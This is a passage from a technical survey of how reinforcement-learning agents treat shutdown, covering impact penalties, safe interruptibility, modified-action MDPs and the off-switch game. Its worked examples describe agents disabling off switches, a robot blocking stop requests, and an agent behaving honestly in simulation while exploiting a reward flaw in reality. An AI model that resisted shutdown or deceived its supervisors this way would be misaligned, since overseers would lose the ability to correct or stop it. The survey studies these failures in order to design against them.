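The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and crushing a crate lowers the value of one to 6. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67, crushing the crate reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13.

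Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which instead measures which states the agent can still reach. If the best route to a state takes N steps, its reachability is γ_r^N, where γ_r is a discount factor for reachability, and a state the agent can't reach scores 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states relative to the baseline. Gains do not count, whereas AUP penalizes both gains and losses.

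### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the dish off the belt because the customer would otherwise have eaten it, which would have been an irreversible change from the starting state.

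Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. In the experiments, agents with several versions of the penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

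The stepwise baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done. The agent is then penalized for saving a vase only once, at the step when it saves it. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two forecasts, one from the state after the action and one from the state after doing nothing, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. They make this comparison at every later step and give less weight to more distant steps.

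This baseline removes good reasons for undoing things along with bad ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Similarly, once the warehouse conveyor is running, it keeps running if the robot does nothing, so leaving it on before a shutdown incurs no penalty, while switching it off counts as an impact.

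Lindner and colleagues also consider a proposal to return to the baseline in which the agent never acted and to reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent has a reason to leave its work intact. They object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its shutdown, because it would keep receiving reward after finishing the task.

### The off-switch experiment

Turner and colleagues tested whether their penalty would stop an agent from disabling its off switch. In their small grid world, called Correction, an agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it earns 1 for reaching a goal. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch by touching it within the first two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before the shutdown and red when it happens. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave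 the switch alone and fail the task.

Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, and λ was 0.67 in the main comparison. The "model-free" agent learned its values from experience and forecast only the single step in the AUP formula.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes that count | Left the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | None | No |
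| AUP with forecast | Doing nothing at this step | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP with forecast | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP with forecast | Starting state | Gains and losses | Only if λ was above 1 |
| AUP with forecast | Doing nothing at this step | Losses | No |
| Model-free AUP | Doing nothing at this step | Gains and losses | Only if λ was above 1 |
| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | No |

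The two results with λ above 1 probably don't show that the agent respects the switch, because the agent has nothing to gain by staying on. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces the value of every auxiliary goal to 0. The penalty then equals the scale, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same environment with their own versions of the penalties. With the never-acted baseline, their results agree with the table. Relative reachability and AUP agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty also counted gains. But with the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under all of their penalties. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the best-performing penalty strength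 between 0.1 and 300 for each test, which may explain part of the disagreement with Turner and colleagues. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method of comparing forecasts did not work in this environment.

How an experiment represents interruption also matters here. Krakovna and colleagues note that their pattern did not hold in another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of its episode.

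### Whether the forecast includes the shutdown

One auxiliary goal is enough to explain most of the table. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is on, γ is 0.9, and the robot will be off from step 3 unless it disables the switch at step 1 or step 2.

In the AUP formula, Q_i(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing once and then acting optimally for goal i. Disabling the switch at step 1 keeps the robot on forever, which makes the goal worth 10. If the robot does nothing at step 1, it does best for this goal by disabling the switch at step 2, and the goal is still worth 10. The two values are equal, so the penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 is 0. At step 2, doing nothing leads to shutdown and is worth only 1, so disabling the switch then has a penalty of 9, which the robot can avoid by disabling it at step 1.

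Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which they count a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch at the first step. A comparison with shutdown would have produced a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

A longer forecast solves this problem if it assumes the robot does nothing throughout. If the robot disables the switch at step 1 and then does nothing until step 9, it is still on and the goal is worth 10. If it does nothing the whole time, it is off and the goal is worth 0. The penalty is therefore 10, and the robot can no longer avoid it by acting early. The never-acted baseline also includes the shutdown, because a robot that never acts never disables the switch. The starting state does not include the shutdown, because the robot is on at that point and can still disable the switch, so the goal is worth 10 both before and after it does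 so.

Even if the forecast includes the shutdown, a penalty on losses alone does not deter the agent from disabling the switch, because disabling it raises the value of the auxiliary goal from 0 to 10. Turner and colleagues therefore penalize gains too, which means penalizing the agent for becoming more capable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty can also discourage changes that people want.

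The stepwise baseline has another weakness in tasks that give a reward at every step, unlike the grid, where reaching the goal is rewarded only once. Suppose the warehouse robot has an AUP penalty of λ for blocking shutdown and no other penalties. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs this penalty only at step 0, so blocking is worth 7 − λ and the robot complies only if λ is above 7. With the never-acted baseline, it incurs the penalty at every step from step 1 on, because it is on and the baseline robot is off. Blocking is then worth −2 + 9 × (1 − λ), so λ only has to be above 7/9, the same threshold as for the reward of an absorbing "off" state. Raising λ above 7 would make the robot comply under the stepwise baseline, but it would also increase any penalties for the robot's ordinary work.

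In Nayebi's single-round model, the null action leaves the world exactly as it is and serves only as a reference point, which the agent can't choose. In this comparison, a running conveyor would stand still and a pending shutdown would not happen. Nayebi handles shutdown more directly, by giving the agent a separate utility that penalizes any change in the probability that the off switch works and has more weight than the task. The agent then doesn't need to forecast its own shutdown, but the modeler has to define what it means for the switch to work.

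### When doing nothing is dangerous

A car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that the null policy is therefore a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. The stepwise baseline has this problem at every step, and the never-acted baseline has it too if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues also mention that an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car crashes in the baseline anyway.

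The same objection applies to the null policy as a model of shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call their requirement that stopping be safe "caution". In Nayebi's version, immediate shutdown must have an expected utility of at least 0 for the human, given the possible starting states. He assumes this in his proof that the agent benefits people. A modeler who represents shutdown with the null policy can at least calculate V∅ with the human's utility as the reward to check the assumption, which would fail for a car that starts at highway speed.

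One reply is to replace the null policy with another fixed policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible, and Krakovna and colleagues add that defining one for all tasks is hard. For shutdown, however, a general definition may be unnecessary. Thorstad makes the requirement to shut down depend on circumstances, because the desirable behavior may vary with them. A car could pull over before switching off, just as many machines come to a controlled stop. The warehouse robot with a pallet in the air could lower it at step 1 and do nothing afterward, which would raise the value of complying from −7.29 to 0.

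Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the forecast of what happens after the agent's action should have the agent follow its current policy rather than do nothing. An agent that does nothing after jumping, for example, can't prepare to land. This is sensible, but using the current policy in the baseline forecast too would be a mistake. If that policy disables the off switch at the next step, the baseline no longer includes the shutdown, and the agent can again disable the switch early without a penalty. A fixed policy of stopping safely avoids this problem as long as it leaves the switch alone. Because this policy needs a working controller, it can represent an orderly stop but not a sudden loss of power.

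## Shutdown as an overridden action

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) models an interruption as a temporary override, during which a policy that the designers wrote in advance chooses the agent's actions. This policy might hold a robot still or steer it away from a cliff. The model has no off state, so the agent keeps receiving observations and rewards during the interruption and regains control afterward.

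Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Orseau and Armstrong argue that this happens because the operator's interventions have become part of the task. They want the robot to learn the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

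An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I gives the probability, after any history, that an interruption is called for, and could be 1 whenever a stop signal arrives. The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during the interruption. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an interruption takes effect once it is called for. The agent therefore follows

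π_INT with probability θ × I, and its own policy π otherwise

θ describes how reliably the button works, not how often people press it. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, θ can rise to 1 over time in such a way that π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. The agent may be learning under constant interruption, but what it learns has to be right for a world in which the interruptions have stopped.

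### Two routes

Suppose a robot makes one delivery per episode and rewards are not discounted. The long route always gives a reward of 0.7. The short route leads through a doorway, where driving on gives 1 and halting gives 0. On half of the trips, an operator replaces "drive on" with "halt".

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that could train this robot. Both learn by bootstrapping from a table of Q-values, which are estimates of what each action is worth in each state, but their targets differ:

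Q-learning target = reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

Sarsa target = reward + γ × Q-value of the action executed in the next state

Both algorithms correctly learn that, at the doorway, driving on has a value of 1 and halting has a value of 0. Q-learning values the short route at 1 because its update uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa values the route at 0.5 because its update uses the value of the action that was taken next, which was "halt" half the time.

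| Algorithm | Short route | Long route | Choice | Average reward while interruptions continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.7 | Short | 0.5 |
| Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.7 | Long | 0.7 |

The Q-learning robot keeps taking the short route despite the interruptions, and it gets less reward as a result. Sarsa's estimates correctly account for the interruptions, so the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the doorway. It would take the short route too if the operator interrupted fewer than 30% of the trips. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that standard Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the Sarsa agent reaches a value of only 1.8 when 2 is available, however long it trains.

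"Safe Sarsa" corrects Sarsa with a small change. It computes the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action was executed. At the doorway, the robot's own policy is to drive on, apart from occasional exploration, so the short route is again worth 1.

The result for Q-learning also depends on how interruptions are recorded in the training data. If an interrupted trip is recorded as "drive on, reward 0", the average for driving on falls to 0.5 and the Q-learning robot avoids the doorway as well. Some methods record interruptions this way. *RECREG* (2026) notes that Recovery RL, in which a backup policy takes over near danger, treats the proposed action as the executed one, which makes interventions part of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends learning from the executed action when a safety module blocks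 the proposed one.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

An agent can't learn the value of an action it never executes. Suppose the robot from the earlier examples complies with the stop request and stands in the aisle, where working earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. The operator replaces "work" with "wait" every time. If the robot's estimate of the value of working in the aisle started at 0, it stays at 0. Complying then seems to be worth 0, so the robot blocks the request, which is worth 7. If the override occasionally fails, the robot can learn through Q-learning that working there is worth 10. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot doesn't block the request, even though it will spend nearly all its time waiting.

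So θ has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning, and it can't approach 1 too quickly. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, on the nth visit to a state the agent explores with probability c/√n and the button fails with probability c′/√n, with c and c′ constants of at most 1. The chance that both happen is c × c′/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is guaranteed to try every action infinitely often. If the button failed with probability 1/n instead, the corresponding sum would be finite and the guarantee would no longer hold.

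Their other schedule sets θ to 1 − c′/log t at step t. If c′ is 1, about 7% of presses would still fail at step one million. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows learning. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

### Deleting the interrupted episodes

A simpler idea is to delete every interrupted episode from the training data. This works in the two-route example because only the uninterrupted trips remain and the short route is worth 1. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that deleting these episodes can fail in other cases.

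In the post's example, an agent chooses between actions a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a junction, which leads at random to a good state or a bad one. The good state gives a reward of 2/3, but the junction is worth only 1/3 on average, so a is worth γ/3 and b is the better choice. If an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and the designers delete those episodes, the junction always leads to the good state in the remaining data. Action a then appears to be worth 2γ/3, so the agent chooses it and is interrupted more often than before.

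In the short-route example, the interruption is unrelated to how the trip would have gone, whereas in the post's example it depends on which state the agent happens to reach. Real operators tend to interrupt when something is going wrong, so deleting the interrupted episodes would make risky actions look safe.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) prove in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that deleting single steps introduces no bias if the interruption affects only which action the agent takes, and not what that action leads to. They need the deletion because Q-learning alone isn't enough when several agents learn side by side. In their example, Adam sometimes brakes his self-driving car by hand, which slows Bob's car behind him. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, even though it is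 never interrupted itself. They propose signaling to every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and discarding those steps.

### Modified-action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize the override. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one extra function,

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

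In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that π gives to a. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behavior the empirical policy. At the doorway, the virtual policy is always to drive on, and the empirical policy is to drive on half the time and otherwise halt. P_A takes the whole policy as input, so it can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in some other state before letting it act. P_A can also represent a faulty motor or a damaged agent.

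In an MDP, several definitions of the best policy coincide. Langlois and Everitt show that they come apart once something modifies the actions:

- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt to the modification in any way that pays. The agent may disable an off switch or change how its policy looks to a supervisor.
- Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for the MDP without modifications, provided that every action is executed infinitely often in every state. So does "Virtual Sarsa", which samples the next action from the virtual policy, as Safe Sarsa does.
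- "Empirical Sarsa", which uses the executed action, takes later modifications into account but ignores the one affecting the current action. In some MAMDPs it has no stable solution at all.

Researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores modifications.

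### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment where the agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, it can complete the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in the real task, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent receives a reward of −3. One time in ten, the agent gets the task it didn't choose.

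They also used two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may hold the agent in place until the episode ends, unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are then random. The expected rewards below are calculated from the payoffs in the first environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
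|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm in the first environment ended with the same policy. The off-switch results were less steady for Virtual Sarsa, whose runs sometimes fluctuated between strategies during training.

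The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, and none of the four algorithms both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. A designer can get both behaviors by recording the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the intended action when the agent is drunk, as long as the modification depends only on what the policy does in the current state.

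The results are less clear for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's action probabilities directly. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, in a small environment that favored whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four algorithms and earned the least reward. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

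### Handing control back

Modeling shutdown as an overridden action works well for a pause. A person chooses the agent's actions for a while, the environment keeps changing, and the agent resumes from the resulting state. But safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns in the long run, so a safely interruptible agent can still act badly when it resumes.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies overrides in simulated drones whose neural networks carry a memory from step to step. During an override, the memory keeps updating on maneuvers that the network didn't choose, and the risk of collision rises after the drone regains control. In the paper's best design, the network takes as input the action it had proposed and whether that action was overridden, which reduced collisions after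 interruptions by 74% compared with a standard network. This design is in some tension with Orseau and Armstrong's approach, in which an interruption looks to the agent like its own decision.

Conrad and colleagues train with a policy-gradient method and exclude overridden steps from the direct policy update, since the network's proposal didn't cause the reward. Rewards during an override still count toward the updates for earlier steps, so a drone could still learn to avoid situations that lead to low-reward interruptions.

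Language-model agents have a similar difficulty. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents built on six models by adding, revising or withdrawing instructions, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent should also prepare its work for a scheduled interruption, such as a shutdown it knows will come at 2 a.m., and they think this may require a completely different solution.

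### Permanent stops and foreseen ones

This encoding represents a permanent stop poorly. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which rules out an absorbing "off" state. The interruption policy also needs a working machine to carry out its actions. The warehouse robot accepts a permanent stop only because of its false estimate of 9, the same estimate that made it comply when a programmer marked the stop as a truncation.

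Langlois and Everitt's off-switch world comes closest to a permanent stop, because the supervisor holds the agent in one cell until the episode ends. The agent can move again in the next episode. If the agent is always overridden in that cell, it never executes another action there, so their convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't strictly apply.

The guarantee also offers little assurance about an agent that can predict an override. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that the method changes only what happens after an interruption, so it can't help if the agent foresees one before the first one happens. A planner with an accurate model of the doorway would value the short route at 0.5 before making any trips, and a planner in the aisle would block the stop request.

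Orseau and Armstrong prove a version of their result for an ideal agent that plans in any deterministic computable environment and, unlike AIXI, keeps exploring. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, but the result is narrower than that, because the agent plans as if its own policy will choose all its future actions, and the environment it models doesn't include the interruption mechanism. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly objects that the approach requires a state space without the agent or the shutdown signals. A real stop button is part of the warehouse, so a capable planner could learn what it does.

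Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruption code would have no reason to keep it. Armstrong's earlier proposal of utility indifference, which partly inspired the 2016 paper, is meant to remove the agent's reason to resist interruption by changing what it values.

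## Shutdown as a fixed payoff or a separate event

An operator who stops a robot usually has a reason, and an agent that learns to ignore interruptions also ignores that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human values, so it treats a press of the off switch as evidence that its plan is bad.

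This evidence can change what the warehouse robot from the earlier examples does. Suppose each step of work is worth 1 to the operator if the pallets are going to the right customers and −1 if they are not, and the robot is 90% sure that they are. Complying with the stop request is worth 0. Blocking it is worth 7 in the first case and −2 − 9 = −11 in the second. If the operator makes requests at random, a request gives no information about the pallets, so blocking is worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 11 = 5.2 and the robot blocks. If she makes a request only when the pallets are going to the wrong customers, the robot learns from it that its work is harmful, and it complies. If she also makes some requests by mistake when the pallets are going to the right customers, the robot still complies as long as she does so in less than about 17% of those cases.

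### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and is considering one action, whose utility to the human is U. It can take the action immediately for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human. If it defers, the human either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0. The game has one round, both players receive the same payoff, and only the human knows U.

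Suppose the robot is about to ship a stack of pallets. The shipment is worth 10 if the address is right and −8 if it is wrong. The robot assigns each case a probability of one half, and the operator knows whether the address is right.

acting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

switching itself off: 0

deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot defers because the operator stops it only when the shipment would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, meaning one who allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than its other moves. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

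The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could ship the pallets, deferring would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that treating the human as part of the environment, pressing the switch with a fixed probability, has the same effect. A press then carries no information about U, so the robot has no reason to welcome it.

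The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the shipment is worth 10 can't gain from asking, and loses if there is any chance that the operator will stop it. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want is bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

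### Moving the zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the payoff for being off to 0 "without loss of generality". This is correct for a single decision-maker, because subtracting the payoff for being off from every payoff changes no decision. But the off-switch game has two decision-makers, and both have to subtract the same number.

Suppose that stopping now would leave a pallet hanging over a busy aisle, so that being off really has a payoff of −9. The operator doesn't know this. She assumes that a stop costs nothing, and switches the robot off if the address is wrong. Deferring is then worth

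0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−9) = 0.5

Acting is still worth 1, so the robot acts without asking. If the operator knew about the hanging pallet, she would let even the wrong shipment go ahead, since −8 is better than −9. Deferring would then be worth 1, the same as acting, and the robot would have no reason to bypass her.

| Payoff for being off | Acting | Deferring, if the operator knows this payoff | Deferring, if she assumes it is 0 | Robot's best move if she assumes it is 0 |
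|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 11 | Switch itself off |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Defer |
| −7 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Defer |
| −9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Act |

The operator's mistake matters only if it changes her decision. If being off has a payoff of −7, she misjudges that payoff but is still right to stop a shipment worth −8. The robot therefore defers for any shutdown payoff between −8 and 10.

This example does not contradict the theorem, because an operator who is wrong about the payoff for being off can make choices that are not rational in the theorem's sense. But it shows that the theorem's rationality requirement is demanding. The operator has to know both what the robot's action would do and what would happen if the robot stopped, so knowing every customer's address is not enough if she doesn't know what the robot is holding up.

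### A robot with the wrong values

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot is wrong because its programmers made a mistake in its reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, a robot maximizes a human's reward while learning what that reward is from the human's behavior.

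In Carey's model, the human recommends an action to the robot at each of several steps. Shutdown is a terminal state that the robot can enter only from certain "button states". The human's reward depends on θ (theta), which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is known only to the human. One path through the model is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50. Another is worth 1, and being off is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programmer has entered the wrong sign, so the robot calculates the value of the first path as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

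The faulty robot values the first path at 2 or more whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ can make it prefer a path worth 1 or a shutdown worth 0. It takes the first path even if the human tells it to stop. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this loss, because the payoff in each is at most 2.

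Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction solves the problem in the simplest version of the model. The human can then get an average of 0.9 by recommending the path worth 1 and switching off any robot that takes the other path. But if there is a route around the button state, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes correctly programmed robots shut down too, so they do no work. Carey also tries setting the shutdown reward equal to the reward the robot would expect if it carried on from the button state. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if it slightly increases it, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

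Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's utility. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, including those meant to give the robot correct beliefs. A supporter of the approach could answer that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its programmers made a mistake. Carey replies that this uncertainty would have to cover everything that could matter, which is intractable to reason about. Carey prefers a guarantee that depends only on one small, verified part of the system working. That is a reasonable standard for a last resort, but a hard-coded stop does not meet it if the robot can avoid the button.

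### What the human cannot see

Even if the robot's values are correct, it may have information that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player its own partial view of the world. They also let the payoff for being off vary with the state of the world instead of fixing it at 0, so their model can represent shutdown while a pallet is hanging.

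In the main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations of version and code type is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore runs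 legacy code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If the human can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

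The same thing can happen in the warehouse even if no one holds a false belief. Suppose stopping has a payoff of −9 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, and only the robot can tell which case it is in. The operator knows the odds, so she expects a payoff of −0.9 from stopping and still prefers it to a shipment worth −8. If the robot always defers, the average payoff is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.55. If it defers except when it sees that stopping is dangerous, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

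If the robot could tell the operator about the danger, she would let the shipment go ahead, and the robot would lose nothing by always deferring. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without reducing the expected payoff. They also construct games with limited communication in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

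This may not be a problem, since the assistant bypasses the human only when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people want. For example, if the human also wants the final say and the payoffs leave this out, the best policy in the model may not be the best one for her.

### Humans who make mistakes

Humans can also give the wrong answer. If the warehouse operator does so with probability ε, and being off is worth 0, deferring is worth 5 − 9ε. The robot defers as long as she is wrong less than 4/9 of the time, so she needs to be only slightly better than guessing. The threshold is this high because the robot itself has little idea whether the address is right.

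A robot that is already confident in its action stops deferring at a much lower rate of human error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, and when she does, the booking is worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she answers wrongly with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

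Neth explains that this result is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts, because a deferring Rob learns Alice's answer but also gives up the option of ignoring it. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, Rob still expects the booking to be good for her after she rejects it. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would have no reason not to listen, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

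Sometimes an assistant should ignore a mistaken human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Neth accepts that ignoring the human can be rational if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people sometimes give the wrong answer, deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

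Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. The theorem about free information covers agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so an advanced AI would probably allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. For any such chance, there is some situation in which the AI should refuse information. The argument doesn't show that these situations are common, but Neth replies that one failure could be irreversible and that supporters of the approach need to show that failures are rare. The hotel example is harder to dismiss because it requires only ordinary human mistakes.

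*The Off-Switch Game* includes an analysis of a human who is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes the earlier game-theoretic version for modeling an irrational human as one who minimizes utility, and proves the original results again for robots that learn from people's preferences.

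The payoff for being off also affects how much human error the robot tolerates. If that payoff is −7 and the operator knows this, deferring is worth 1.5 − 9ε, so the robot defers only if she is wrong less than about 6% of the time, compared with 44% when the payoff is 0. Making stops safer can therefore make a robot more willing to defer, even if its operator's judgment does not improve.

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the warehouse robot could disable its switch, look up the customer's address, and ship the pallets only if the address was right. This plan is worth 5, the same as deferring to a perfect operator and more than deferring to one who makes mistakes.

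### Request, decision and event

In the off-switch game, the robot always stops when a human presses the switch. *Human Control*, by Carey and Everitt, treats the press and the robot's stopping as separate steps in a causal diagram, where each variable can affect later ones.

| Variable | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | The agent's decisions before any request | The robot gives its shipping list to a scheduling program |
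| H | The human's request | The operator tells the robot to stop |
| D₂ | The agent's decision about whether to obey | The robot switches off its motors |
| S | Whether the agent and any subagents have shut down | The program keeps sending out forklifts |
| U | The human's utility | The wrong customer receives the pallets |

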